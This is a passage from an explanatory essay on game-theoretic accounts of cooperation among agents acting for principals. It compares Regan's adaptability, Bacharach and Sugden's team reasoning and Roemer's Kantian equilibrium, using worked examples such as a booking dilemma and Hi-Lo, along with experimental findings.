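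Regan points out that his own decision procedure might do harm. Suppose a mad telepath will blow up a department store if Whiff follows the procedure. Whiff would then do better not to follow it, but the definition of adaptability does not reflect this, because it counts only the consequences of the acts agents choose and not the consequences of how they choose them. Regan concedes the point but argues that no theory can avoid every such failure. A theory about acts alone fails in ordinary cases like the two buttons, and if a theory requires anything more than an act, someone might punish agents for meeting that requirement. He thinks mad telepaths are rare enough, and the benefits of coordination large enough, to favour his theory.

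### Adaptability for loyal agents

Regan's cooperators all share the same aim, unlike loyal agents. He briefly considers two prisoners who escape their dilemma although they have different aims. He grants that many people would call this cooperation. He suggests that a slight extension of his account might cover the case, since the prisoners have parallel interests in escaping their dilemma, but he does not develop the extension.

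The two simpler properties, PropAU and PropCOP, do not both carry over to loyal agents. The counterpart of PropAU is that any agent who satisfies the theory does the best it can for its own principal, given what the others do. The counterpart of PropCOP is that the outcome is Pareto efficient if everyone satisfies the theory. In the booking game, the first requires both agents to flood, which is not efficient. Requiring agents to decide in a certain way cannot help, because the flooding itself causes the loss. The best plan for both Ana and Ben requires their agents to do less than the best act available, which the best plan for Whiff and Poof never does.

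An agent-relative counterpart of adaptability must therefore apply to the whole group of agents who satisfy the theory. It could set two conditions on their joint plan, given how everyone else behaves. First, no other plan open to them would be better for one of their principals without being worse for another. Second, none of their principals does worse than if each of these agents had done its best for its own principal. In the booking game, if only one agent satisfies the theory, it must flood. If both satisfy it, both must hold back, because the first condition fails if both flood, and the second fails if only one floods, since the other agent's principal then gets 0 instead of 1.

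Regan's proof still works for this version. Suppose the theory is exclusively act-oriented and Ben's agent floods. Holding back cannot be acceptable for Ana's agent, because Ana would get 0. That result would break the first condition if only her agent satisfied the theory, and the second if both agents did. So flooding must be acceptable for her agent and, by the same reasoning, for Ben's agent when Ana's floods. Both agents can therefore satisfy the theory by flooding, but each principal then gets 1, which breaks the first condition.

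Parfit's R2 requires an agent to contribute if it believes that enough others will. It fails this test because two booking agents that each correctly expect the other to flood can both satisfy it by flooding. Here R2 gives the booking game the structure of Whiff and Poof. An agent that wrongly expects the other to hold back does even worse for its principal, who gets 0, because R2 requires the agent to hold back and it does so alone.

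R2 can also require agents to contribute when the agent-relative test requires them not to. Take the ten agents from Parfit's threshold case, where a contribution takes 4 from the agent's own principal and gives each of the ten principals 1. Suppose seven agents violate Parfit's revised morality by contributing although each expects nobody else to. The other three satisfy it and know that the seven are contributing. If these three contribute, their principals get 6 each, and if they stay out, their principals get 7 each. The agent-relative test requires them to stay out, while R2 requires them to contribute because there are more than enough contributors. R2's answer is more attractive, at least to anyone who thinks free-riding is unfair. The agent-relative test considers only how well the agents who satisfy a theory serve their own principals, so it allows them to free-ride together on everyone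 else.

Loyal agents could adapt Regan's procedure by looking for others willing to adopt a plan that meets both conditions. But several such plans may favour different principals, so the agents would also need a way to choose among them. Unlike Regan's cooperators, they would then need a further reason to do their part. Once Whiff knows that Poof will push, he can do nothing better than push as well. But if Ana's agent knows that Ben's agent will hold back, it can still gain 1 for Ana by flooding.

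## How does a team reasoner decide what to do?

A team reasoner works out which joint plan is best for the team and does its part. It does not ask whether it could do better by departing from the plan, which is the question that leads Ana's agent to flood. Bacharach and Sugden developed this idea separately. It offers an explanation of cooperation in dilemmas like the booking game, but the clearest argument for it comes from a game in which no player can gain by double-crossing another.

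### Why game theorists cannot recommend "high"

Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet, and their agents must each reserve one of two times without communicating. Meeting at the better time, "high", is worth 2 to each principal, and meeting at the worse time, "low", is worth 1. If the agents choose different times, Ana and Ben don't meet.

| | Ben's agent chooses high | Ben's agent chooses low |
|---|---|---|
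| **Ana's agent chooses high** | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| **Ana's agent chooses low** | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo, and Whiff and Poof's buttons have the same structure. Almost everyone finds the choice obvious. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) included Hi-Lo among its experiments, and Gold's *Team Reasoning* reports that 54 of the 56 players chose high.

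Standard game theory cannot explain why this is the right choice. Game theorists usually assume that players are rational, meaning that each maximises its expected payoff given what it believes the others will do. They also assume that this is common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Ana's agent thinks that Ben's agent will choose high with probability *p*. It then expects 2*p* from high and 1 − *p* from low, so high is better if *p* is more than one third. But the assumptions don't determine *p*. Ana's agent has reason to expect high only if Ben's agent has reason to choose it, and Ben's agent has reason to choose high only if it can expect Ana's agent to choose it too. The same reasoning supports low equally well. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that no valid argument from these assumptions leads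 perfectly rational players to high.

Ana's agent knows nothing about what Ben's agent will choose, but it can't justify choosing high by treating that choice as a coin toss. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, show that arguments of this kind undermine themselves. Under the coin-toss assumption, high is worth 1 on average and low only a half. If that justified choosing high, Ben's agent would see this too and would choose high for certain, so its choice would not be like a coin toss.

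Altruism doesn't help either, because the two principals' payoffs are equal in each cell. An agent that gives some weight to the other principal's payoff ends up with the same numbers, and an agent that adds the two payoffs gets another Hi-Lo game with every number doubled.

### From "What should I do?" to "What should we do?"

The obvious reason for choosing high is that both agents choosing high is the best thing the two of them can do. Game theorists cannot use this reason as long as each agent asks only what it should do itself. In team reasoning, an agent asks what the group should do, and proceeds in four steps:

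1. It sees the group as a single agent pursuing a single objective, and sees itself as part of that group. This is called group identification.
2. It ranks the available joint plans by how well they achieve the group's objective.
3. It picks the plan that ranks highest.
4. It does its own part in that plan.

In Hi-Lo, the highest-ranking plan is for both agents to choose high, so each chooses high. Neither agent has to predict the other's choice before making its own, so the regress does not arise.

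The simplest version of the theory requires common knowledge that all members identify with the group and share the same objective for it, and that one plan is better than all the others. If two plans tie for best, this reasoning does not determine what anyone should do. Gold and Sugden point out that it also works for a group of one, where it amounts to ordinary individual reasoning. They therefore regard individual reasoning as a special case of team reasoning.

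To apply the steps to the booking game, the agents need an objective for the pair. The total of the two payoffs will do for now, although it is more controversial when principals have unequal stakes. Mutual restraint has the highest total, so it is the best plan, and Ana's agent does its part by holding back.

Team reasoning differs from altruism, although agents that each aimed individually at the highest total would also hold back here. In an example from Gold and Sugden, each principal gets 8 if both agents hold back and 6 if both flood, while a lone flooder gets 10 for its principal and leaves the other with 0. This is still a dilemma, since flooding is better for an agent's own principal whatever the other agent does. The average payoff is 8 if both hold back, 6 if both flood and 5 if only one floods. An agent that aims at the highest average should therefore hold back if the other will,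 but flood if the other will flood. Altruism has turned the dilemma into a game like Hi-Lo, in which the agents may still both flood, whereas agents that reason as a team both hold back.

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that anyone who recommends restraint in a true dilemma has made "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, the payoffs should already include everything a player cares about, so flooding gets Ana's agent more of what it wants whatever Ben's agent does, and an agent that holds back must have been playing for different payoffs. Gold and Sugden accept this reasoning for an agent that thinks of itself as an individual, but they reject Binmore's assumption that only individuals can be agents. They reply that the payoffs represent what each agent wants *as an individual*, and that an agent that sees itself as part of the pair may want something else.

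Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, use the same idea to explain what it means to act together. Suppose two people share a stock of fish, and each intends to take a large catch because that is better for her whatever the other does. Each also correctly expects the other to do the same. It would be odd to say that the two intend to deplete the stock together, yet some philosophers' definitions of a collective intention seem to cover this case. Gold and Sugden argue that whether an intention is collective depends on how people arrive at it. The two who overfish have only matching individual intentions, but they would have a collective one if they both limited their catch because that was the best plan for the pair.

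### What makes an agent think as part of a "we"?

Bacharach thought that identifying with a group is a psychological process, not a choice. Common interests, a shared fate, membership of the same social category or meeting face to face may set it off. He compared it to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, since a person may see a game as a problem "for me" or "for us". People can influence how others see a situation, for instance by asking "Would you like to dance?", but they cannot just decide to see it differently themselves.

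Bacharach suggested that people are more likely to identify with a group when a game has a Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. He called this feature strong interdependence, and both Hi-Lo and the booking game have it. But in the booking game, an agent can also double-cross the other by flooding when it expects the other to hold back. An agent that notices this may stop thinking of the two of them as "us".

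Bacharach's theory would explain why nearly everyone chooses high in Hi-Lo while people disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. According to Gold and Sugden, typically 40 to 50% of people cooperate when they play the dilemma once, anonymously and for money. People also disagree about whether cooperating is rational, and some on each side find their answer obvious. On Bacharach's view both sides are right, given how they see the game. The figures are only weak evidence for the theory, because a population in which about half the people are altruistic might behave the same way.

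For Sugden, team reasoning is a way of reasoning that a person may choose to endorse. People who see themselves as members of a team still have to decide whether to reason as a team, and those who endorse team reasoning act on it only if they have assurance that the others endorse it too. This can sound circular, because each person's reasoning depends on everyone else's. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty under which each country commits itself by ratifying but does not have to act until a certain number of countries have ratified. People could get assurance from public commitments or from experience. For example, if strangers in a town usually give directions when asked, a newcomer might take this as evidence that people there reason as a team.

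Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about what team members want. In Bacharach's theory, a team member adopts the group's objective and may pursue it even when others do not, which matters when an agent doubts its partners. In Sugden's, a team member is ready to do its part but need not want to pursue the objective alone.

### Can it be rational to choose the team?

Neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks that instrumental rationality can require anyone to reason as a team. Instrumental rationality is choosing good means to one's aims, and they hold that every aim belongs to some agent, so we must settle who the agent is before we can ask what would be rational. If Ana's agent reasons as an individual whose aim is that Ana does well, it correctly concludes that it should flood, but if it reasons as part of the pair, it correctly concludes that it should hold back. Neither conclusion refutes the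 other, because they rest on different assumptions about who is acting.

The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that people can identify their goals first and then ask which unit of agency, the individual or some group, would best achieve them. An individual may see that a group she belongs to can achieve something she prefers to anything she could achieve alone. Ana's agent, for example, might notice that the two agents can get Ana 3 by acting as a pair but only 1 by acting as individuals.

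This comparison leaves out cases where only one of the agents reasons as a team member. Whichever way Ben's agent reasons, Ana gets 1 more if her agent reasons as an individual, so choosing how to reason is another version of the booking game. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, make a similar point about the philosopher David Gauthier, who has long argued that it can be rational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If Gauthier judges by the individual's goals, as Hurley does, he has to explain why it is rational to cooperate when not cooperating would serve those goals better.

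Hurley's proposal has trouble even with Hi-Lo, where there is no temptation. Team reasoning leads Ana's agent to choose high, which is best for Ana only if Ben's agent also chooses high. An agent that decides as an individual whether to join the team therefore faces the same regress as before. Hurley's proposal works better if each agent can see how the other reasons and will reason as a team member only if the other does. Ana's agent would then get her 3 by joining the team and 1 by staying out. But its choice would then affect what Ben's agent does, so the situation would no longer be a true dilemma.

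Hurley may instead have meant that the goals come from morality and are agent-neutral. Regan's theory works this way because his cooperators want the best results whichever group they act with. But Karpus and Gold observe that this turns team reasoning into a theory of moral choice, which many of its supporters do not intend. It also gives no reason to a loyal agent that aims for its own principal to do well. Gold notes that Gauthier and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson both believe something like team reasoning is rational but admit they have no argument that proves it.

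Bacharach and Sugden seem to have the stronger case. Team reasoning can explain why restraint is rational for an agent that already thinks of itself as part of the pair, but it does not show that an agent must think of itself that way.

### Do people reason this way?

Experimenters usually test team reasoning by looking at people's choices, partly because the reasoning may not be conscious. But cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence of team reasoning. Gold explains that people who identify with a group also tend to like its members more and expect more cooperation from them, and either could lead them to cooperate.

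A theory about levels of strategic thinking also predicts that players will choose high in Hi-Lo, so that choice is not good evidence of team reasoning either. In the usual version, known as cognitive hierarchy theory, level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players assume that everyone else is at level 0 and choose the best reply, level-2 players choose the best reply to level 1, and so on. A level-1 player chooses high in Hi-Lo because it is worth 1 on average against a random player, while low is worth a half. The player's belief about the other may be wrong, but it leads to the right choice without the player thinking in terms of "us".

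Colman, Pulford and Rose ran two experiments with the same 81 people, most of them students. In the first, people chose how to divide money between themselves and an unknown partner in several short stories. In a story about raising funds for charity, 59% chose £5 for themselves and £6 for their partner, while 35% chose £6 for themselves and £4 for their partner. In a story about online poker with similar choices, only 22% chose the option with the highest total, and 59% chose the one that gave them the most. So the description of the situation made a large difference, as Bacharach would expect. But Sugden (2008), in *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, objects that this experiment cannot distinguish team reasoning from simply wanting to benefit both people. Each option added fixed amounts to the two people's earnings whatever the partner chose, so someone who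 wanted the highest total could find the right option without thinking about a joint plan.

The second experiment used five abstract games with three options each. Every game had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. In the first game, each player got £8 if both chose the option that was best for the pair, and £6 in the equilibrium. The table shows how many people chose each option and which option a level-1 player would pick, which is the best reply to a random choice.

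| Game | Chose the best option for the pair | Chose the equilibrium option | Chose the third option | Best reply to a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third option |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 4% | Equilibrium option |
| 3 | 56% | 5% | 40% | Tie between the pair's best and the third |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 6% | Best option for the pair |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% | Equilibrium option |

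In every game, more than half of the players chose the best option for the pair, although its lead over the equilibrium option was not statistically significant in games 2 and 5. Depending on the game, 76 to 88% of those who chose it expected their partner to do the same. A player who was right about this could have earned £1 more by choosing differently, so these players were apparently not just trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

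Sugden thinks that some of these people were team reasoners and that cognitive hierarchy theory best explains the others' choices. According to Karpus and Gold, he suggested a mixture of 50% team reasoners, 40% level-1 players and 10% level-0 players. The table fits this suggestion fairly well. In game 4, where team reasoners and level-1 players would choose the same option, 86% of people chose it. In the other games, most of those who did not choose the best option for the pair chose a best reply to a partner who chooses at random.

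People may instead expect others to choose as they do, and so treat their own choice as evidence of what their partner will choose. In *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) accept that this might explain their results, but argue that it fails to predict the intuitively right choice in some simple games where the best outcome for the team is asymmetric.

Bardsley and colleagues designed games in which team reasoners and level-1 players should choose differently. In one game, two people each chose one of four options and earned money only if their choices matched. Matching on any of the first three paid each person 10, and matching on the fourth paid 9. The players saw no labels or positions to tell the first three apart. A level-1 player picks one of these three, since each is worth 2.5 on average against a random player and the fourth is worth 2.25.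 But if both players pick among the three at random, they match only a third of the time and earn 3.33 each on average. A team reasoner therefore chooses the fourth option, which gives each player 9 if both reason this way.

The researchers ran one experiment in Amsterdam, where the results supported team reasoning, and another in Nottingham, where they supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The researchers suspected that other tasks in the same sessions had influenced the players. In Amsterdam, people also picked the odd one out from lists of words, which may have drawn their attention to the unique option. The other tasks in Nottingham gave people more scope to pick their favourites, which may have drawn them towards the higher payoffs.

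Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden got similarly mixed results in 2013 from eleven games in which two people tried to choose the same slice of a pie. In one game, two of the slices paid 10 to one player and 9 to the other, each favouring a different player, and the third paid 9 to both. Level-1 players should choose the slice that pays them 10, but 74% of people chose the equal slice, as team reasoning predicts. In another game, the first two slices paid 10 to both players and the third paid 9 to both. Only 18% chose the third slice, although it was the only one on which the players could be sure of matching. Karpus and Gold report that team reasoning correctly predicted the most common choice in seven of the eleven games. Cognitive hierarchy theory could explain three of those seven and all of the other four. The experimenters suggest, as one possible explanation, that some people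 want what is best for the group but don't consider the risk of a mismatch.

Later tests have not settled the question. In 2014, Colman and other colleagues used twelve more complicated games, and players' choices were spread over several options. Karpus and Gold suggest that many players may have been choosing at random or replying to a random choice. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) used new games to separate team reasoning from replying to a random choice, and its results were inconsistent with the latter.

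Karpus and Gold reviewed the evidence up to 2016 and called it "at best, mixed". They noted that none of the experiments they reviewed had tried to find out how people come to reason as a team. It therefore remains unclear whether people start doing so without choosing to, as Bacharach believed, or decide to do it, and, if they do choose, how much their decision depends on assurance about the others.

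## How does a Kantian optimizer decide what to do?

A Kantian optimizer takes the action that would give it the highest payoff if everyone took it. In the booking game, it compares only the two joint plans in which both agents do the same thing, and it holds back because its principal gets more when both agents hold back than when both flood. Unlike a team reasoner, it does not have to see itself as part of a pair.

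Game theorists usually assume that an agent asks which action is best for it, given what the others do. Roemer calls such agents Nash optimizers. They treat other agents' actions as part of their environment, whereas Kantian optimizers treat them as part of the action they are choosing. Roemer changes only the question agents ask, not their payoffs. Behavioural economists usually explain cooperation by changing the payoffs instead. They assume that people want something besides their own gain, such as fairness or the "warm glow" of doing good, and then look for a Nash equilibrium of the altered game. Roemer doubts that people can care deeply about large numbers of strangers, but he thinks they readily cooperate for their own benefit. For example, two people may build a house together because each needs somewhere to live, even if neither cares whether the other has a home.

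### The simple Kantian equilibrium

Suppose all agents have the same actions to choose from. A joint plan is a simple Kantian equilibrium if they all take the same action and none of them would prefer that they all took a different one. Let *V*ᵢ(*x*, *x*, …, *x*) be what agent *i*'s principal gets when everyone takes action *x*. The equilibrium action is the *x* that maximizes this payoff for every *i*.

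Mutual restraint is the simple Kantian equilibrium of the booking game, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, the simple Kantian equilibrium is for both agents to choose high. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017) point out in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation* that an agent can work out what to do without knowing the others' payoffs. It needs to know only that they have the same actions available.

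If agents can also choose at random, a Kantian optimizer may hold back only some of the time. Suppose each booking agent holds back with probability *p*. Ana's average payoff is then 1 + 2*p*, so her agent would like both of them to hold back for certain. But if a lone flooder got 8 for its principal instead of 4, Ana's average payoff would be 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*², which is largest when *p* is three quarters. She would then get 3.25 on average, slightly more than the 3 she gets if both agents always hold back. Roemer shows that holding back at random beats always holding back in a prisoner's dilemma whenever a lone defector gains more, compared with mutual cooperation, than the other player loses.

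The same question works when agents choose how much to do. Suppose two agents put efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂ into maintaining a shared resource. Each principal gets *x*₁ + *x*₂, minus the square of its own agent's effort. Each agent's effort therefore benefits both principals equally, but only its own principal bears the deduction.

If Ana's agent is a Nash optimizer, it takes *x*₂ as fixed and maximises *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁². Raising *x*₁ adds to Ana's payoff at a rate of 1 and subtracts from it at a rate of 2*x*₁, so the agent chooses an effort of one half. Ben's agent does the same. If Ana's agent is a Kantian optimizer, it looks for the effort *x* that it would like both agents to make. If both made it, Ana would get 2*x* − *x*². Raising *x* adds to her payoff at a rate of 2 and subtracts from it at a rate of 2*x*, so her agent chooses an effort of 1.

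| Effort by Ana's agent | Effort by Ben's agent | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Two Kantian optimizers get 1 for each principal, while two Nash optimizers get 0.75 each. Ana's payoff would still rise to 1.25 if her agent alone cut its effort to one half.

An agent that wanted the highest total for both principals would also choose an effort of 1, so an observer could not tell it from a Kantian optimizer. Roemer acknowledges that in a symmetric game, where swapping the players' positions swaps their payoffs, one can always redescribe a simple Kantian equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium among complete altruists. But the altruists may have other equilibria too. In Gold and Sugden's dilemma, two altruists may both flood, whereas Kantian optimizers hold back. Roemer adds that when payoffs are not symmetric,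 no simple change in what people want will reproduce the Kantian result.

### Changing everyone's effort together

Agents whose principals have different costs or tastes will rarely agree on one level of effort for everybody, so Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, has each agent consider changing everyone's contribution by the same factor. A joint plan is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no agent would prefer any such change. For example, a woman who is thinking of fishing 5% longer asks whether she would like everyone on the lake to fish 5% longer. She would keep what she caught in the extra time, but the others' extra fishing would make her hours less productive. Roemer recalls that he thought of this version twenty years before the much simpler one, in which everyone takes the same action.

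In an additive Kantian equilibrium, no agent would prefer that everyone increase or decrease their effort by the same amount. In Roemer's example, a group of hunters share their catch equally, and a hunter who would like a two-hour nap asks whether he would be happy if all the hunters took one. Agents may contribute different amounts in both versions, and when effort is more burdensome for some than for others, the choice of version can affect how much each has to do.

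In the effort game, agents following either version would each choose an effort of 1. If both scaled that effort by a factor *r*, each principal would get 2*r* − *r*², which is largest when *r* is 1. If both added an amount *a* to it, each principal would get 1 − *a*², which is largest when *a* is 0.

If both agents do nothing, they are in a multiplicative equilibrium, even though this is worse for both principals than the Nash equilibrium. Multiplying zero effort by any number still gives zero, so neither agent would gain from the change. Roemer excludes such cases by requiring every agent's effort to be positive. Doing nothing is not an additive equilibrium, because adding 1 to both efforts raises each principal's payoff from 0 to 1.

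### Why Kantian equilibria are efficient

Roemer's main theorem is that every simple, additive or positive multiplicative Kantian equilibrium of a strictly monotone game is Pareto efficient. A game is strictly monotone if every agent's payoff always rises when another agent does more, as in the effort game, or if every agent's payoff always falls, as in overfishing.

The proof starts with a game in which more effort by others always helps. Let *x*\* be everyone's effort in a simple Kantian equilibrium, and suppose another joint plan were better for at least one principal and worse for none.

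1. Find the agent that does the most in the other plan, and call its effort *M*.
2. Suppose all the other agents raised their efforts to *M*. This agent's principal would gain if any of them had been doing less, because more effort by others always helps.
3. The agent would then prefer everyone doing *M* to everyone doing *x*\*. But in a simple Kantian equilibrium, no agent prefers a different common effort, so this is impossible.
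4. If nobody had been doing less than *M*, the other plan was already a common effort. At least one agent would prefer it to *x*\*, which is impossible for the same reason.

When more effort by others does harm, the proof starts with the agent that makes the least effort and lowers everyone else's effort to that level. For a multiplicative equilibrium, it starts with the agent whose effort has grown by the largest factor and scales everyone's effort by that factor. The additive proof uses the largest amount added instead.

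The booking game is strictly monotone if agents may choose at random. Whatever Ana's agent does, Ana's average payoff rises steadily as Ben's agent becomes more likely to hold back. So any pair of probabilities that is better for one principal than mutual restraint is worse for the other.

The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and it compares the equilibrium only with other outcomes the game allows. If fishers keep what they catch, for example, the theorem does not show whether they could all do better by fishing differently and redistributing the fish. Roemer proves separately that they could not, provided they are in a multiplicative equilibrium in which all of them fish.

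### What counts as the same action?

Suppose Ana and Ben want to spend an evening together. Ana would rather see a dance performance and Ben a boxing match, and their agents must buy the tickets without communicating. Game theorists call this kind of game the battle of the sexes. The payoffs here follow a version Roemer uses, in which each person gets a small payoff from attending their preferred event alone.

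| | Ben's agent books the dance | Ben's agent books the boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent books the dance** | Ana 3, Ben 2 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |
| **Ana's agent books the boxing** | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana 2, Ben 3 |

Ana's agent would like both agents to book the dance, and Ben's would like both to book the boxing. No single action is best for both principals, so the game as described has no simple Kantian equilibrium. Roemer solves this by describing the actions as "book my principal's favourite" and "book the other principal's favourite". The agents now agree on the first action, since each principal gets 1 if both agents take it and 0 if both take the second. But Ana and Ben then spend the evening apart, although going to either event together would be better for both.

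In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) objects that it is unintuitive to call this outcome Kantian. Randomizing helps only a little. Under Roemer's descriptions, the best common policy is to book one's own principal's favourite with probability five eighths, which gives each principal about 1.56 on average, compared with 1.5 in the corresponding Nash equilibrium. Istrate prefers a solution in which the agents share the result of a coin toss and both book the event it selects, which would give each principal 2.5 on average. The efficiency theorem does not apply under Roemer's descriptions because the game is not strictly monotone. When Ben's agent becomes more likely to book Ben's favourite, Ana may gain or lose, depending on what her own agent is doing.

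The philosopher David Lewis had earlier given an example in which doing the same thing succeeds or fails depending on how the actions are described. Two people are cut off during a telephone call, and exactly one of them must ring back. If the possible actions are "ring back" and "wait", doing the same thing always fails, because either both people get an engaged signal or neither rings. If the actions are instead "ring back only if you made the original call" and "ring back only if you received it", doing the same thing always succeeds. Lewis thought it dangerous to define coordination as doing what others do, since this is true only under suitable descriptions, some of them contrived. Even the second pair of actions leaves a tie, because neither person cares who rings.

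Natalie Gold concludes that a simple Kantian equilibrium is always an equilibrium *under a description*. If Ana and Ben go out every week, their agents could alternate between the two events, but symmetry does not determine which comes first or rule out two dances followed by two boxing matches. Roemer complains that behavioural economists can explain any behaviour by attributing suitable wants to people. Gold replies that a Kantian theorist with enough freedom to describe actions could likewise fit a rule to any behaviour after the fact.

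Even the result in the booking game depends on how the options are described. Suppose they are described as "favour Ana" and "favour Ben". Favouring Ana means that her agent floods and Ben's holds back, and favouring Ben means the reverse. Ana's agent prefers that both agents favour Ana, which would give her 4, so it floods. Ben's agent prefers that both favour Ben, so it floods too, and each principal gets 1. A rule against descriptions that mention particular people seems reasonable, but Roemer's definition does not include one.

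Roemer believes that many people ask the simple Kantian question in everyday life. He does not think multiplicative and additive reasoning come naturally, and he mainly recommends them to groups that want to cooperate. Such a group can agree beforehand on what counts as the same action. Agents that cannot communicate have to hope that they all find the same description obvious.

Sometimes no good description is available. Istrate discusses a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which each of 20 people may send in their name, and a sender wins a prize only if nobody else sends one. If they all follow the same policy independently, they do best when each sends a name with probability one in 20. Somebody then wins only about 38% of the time, whereas drawing lots would always produce a winner. Istrate also proves that finding the best common way of randomizing is NP-hard even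 in symmetric two-player games, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Rational, moral or magical?

Ana's agent compares only two of the four joint plans in the booking game, but its choice doesn't rule out the other two. The political theorist Jon Elster, whom Istrate quotes, considers this a form of magical thinking, in which people act as if they could "have a causal influence on outcomes that are effectively outside their control". If Ana's agent held back because it believed this would make Ben's agent hold back, it would be plainly mistaken.

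An experiment by Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre gives some reason to doubt that cooperators believe their choices can influence whatever their payoff depends on. Participants chose between a circle, which paid €10 or €1, and a square, which paid €15 or €6. For 46 participants, the higher amount depended on another participant choosing the circle, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma, and 13 of them (28%) chose the circle. For another 20, the higher amount depended on the temperature in Istanbul being below 16°C, and none of them chose the circle. So people did not act as if their choice could change the weather, though they might still have believed that it could affect another person's choice, or that it was a good sign of what that person would do. When the researchers asked cooperators in several such experiments for their reasons, the most common answer was that joint earnings would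 be higher, and the next most common was that they would like everybody to make the same choice.

An agent can also expect the others to choose as it does without believing that its choice influences theirs. In Hofstadter's account of superrationality, if a problem has only one rational answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it. This inference could be sound for agents known to think alike, but it depends on evidence about how the others reason. Ana's agent may lack that evidence, and Roemer's definition does not include it.

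Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, argues that Kantian optimization is "not irrational". He is more cautious in later work, where he accepts that the Nash equilibrium is the rational solution when people truly play a game only once, and thinks that the Kantian question is natural where experience or a common culture gives people reason to trust one another. But while well-placed trust protects a Kantian optimizer from exploitation, it gives the agent no reason to pass up the extra 1 that its principal would get from flooding.

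That reason, it seems, must be moral. Roemer writes that many people take the action they would like everyone to take because they think it is the right thing to do. He insists that their morality shows in how they optimize, not in what they want. After commentators pressed him on the point, he admitted in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (Roemer 2020) that he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimization is a rational or a moral approach.

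Istrate takes a general definition of Kantian equilibrium from Sher's *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020). It begins with some way of varying everyone's actions together, such as scaling them by a common factor. A joint plan is a Kantian equilibrium if no agent would do better if everyone varied their actions in that way. The definition identifies the common changes that agents would welcome, but it does not explain why they should consider only common changes. A justification would have to supply that reason, and a moral view could do so. Ana's agent might refuse on grounds of fairness to flood while expecting Ben's to hold back, because it would be making an exception for itself that it would not want Ben's agent to make. It could refuse while knowing that flooding would gain Ana 1, so the refusal requires no false belief about causes.

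### How close is this to Kant?

Kant held that people should act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to become universal laws. The philosopher Elijah Millgram explains that a maxim includes both what someone means to do and why, and that Kant's principle tests whether an action is permissible. Roemer's question is about the action itself, whatever the reason for it, and its answer is the best common action, whereas Kant's test only rules out some actions. Roemer also judges common actions by the agent's own payoff, a narrower standard than what a person could will as a law for everyone.

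A maxim can lead people in different positions to act differently. In *Constructing the Formula of Universal Law*, Braham and van Hees represent a maxim as a rule that assigns an intended action and an intended outcome to each situation. "Request only the slots my principal needs" could be part of such a rule, and a busy agent following it would send more requests than an idle one. Braham and van Hees objected that Kant's principle is about maxims, while Roemer's theory is about actions. Roemer replied that he presumed they were right.

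The problem of description also arises for maxims. To say what would happen if everyone adopted the same maxim, Braham and van Hees have to include in their model a relation that determines which people's maxims are similar. Istrate calls the connection between Kantian equilibria and Kant's ideas "quite loose", which seems fair. Roemer keeps Kant's idea that one should not exempt oneself from what one wants of others, but leaves out most of the rest.

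### Is it a kind of team reasoning?

Kantian optimizers and team reasoners both evaluate joint plans instead of responding to what others do. Gold suggests that Kantian optimization might be a special case of team reasoning, in which the members have common knowledge that they all reason this way and consider only symmetric plans. In a symmetric game, this restriction ensures that they rank the plans the same way. Each booking agent ranks mutual restraint above mutual flooding by looking only at its own principal's payoff, so the agents don't need a separate team objective. Gold's suggestion fits the simple version of Kantian optimization best, because in a multiplicative or additive equilibrium only the change under consideration has to be the same for everyone.

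In Istrate's formal comparison of the two theories, team reasoners choose the plan that ranks highest by some team objective. The objective only has to rank one plan above another when the first is better for everyone, so any Pareto efficient plan ranks first under some objective, even the plan in which Ana's agent floods alone and Ben gets nothing. Istrate's Kantian agents must instead all follow the same program. They may base their actions on shared random draws, but the program must treat them symmetrically.

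In the booking game, such a program could have both agents hold back, which gives each principal 3, or toss a fair coin to decide which agent floods, which gives each an average of 2, so the agents hold back. If a lone flooder got 8, the coin toss would give each principal an average of 4, and the agents would choose it. Istrate proves that some team objective supports every plan these Kantian agents choose, but that the reverse is not true. The result depends on this extended definition of Kantian equilibrium, which covers only games with a certain kind of symmetry. Under Roemer's own descriptions of the battle of the sexes, Ana and Ben end up at separate events with 1 each, and no team would choose that plan when both could have had at least 2.

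The two theories can also differ when only one agent has anything to give. Suppose Ana's agent again has a free slot that is worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Ben. A team that wants the highest total will give the slot to Ben. A Kantian optimizer cannot compare common actions here, because Ben's agent has no slot to give away. For games in which players have different roles, Roemer suggests imagining that chance assigned the roles. Ana's agent would then ask what it would want the holder of such a slot to do if each agent had an equal chance of holding it. Giving the slot away would be worth 1.5 to Ana on average and keeping it 1, so her agent would give it to Ben, even though Ana actually loses 2 and gets nothing back.

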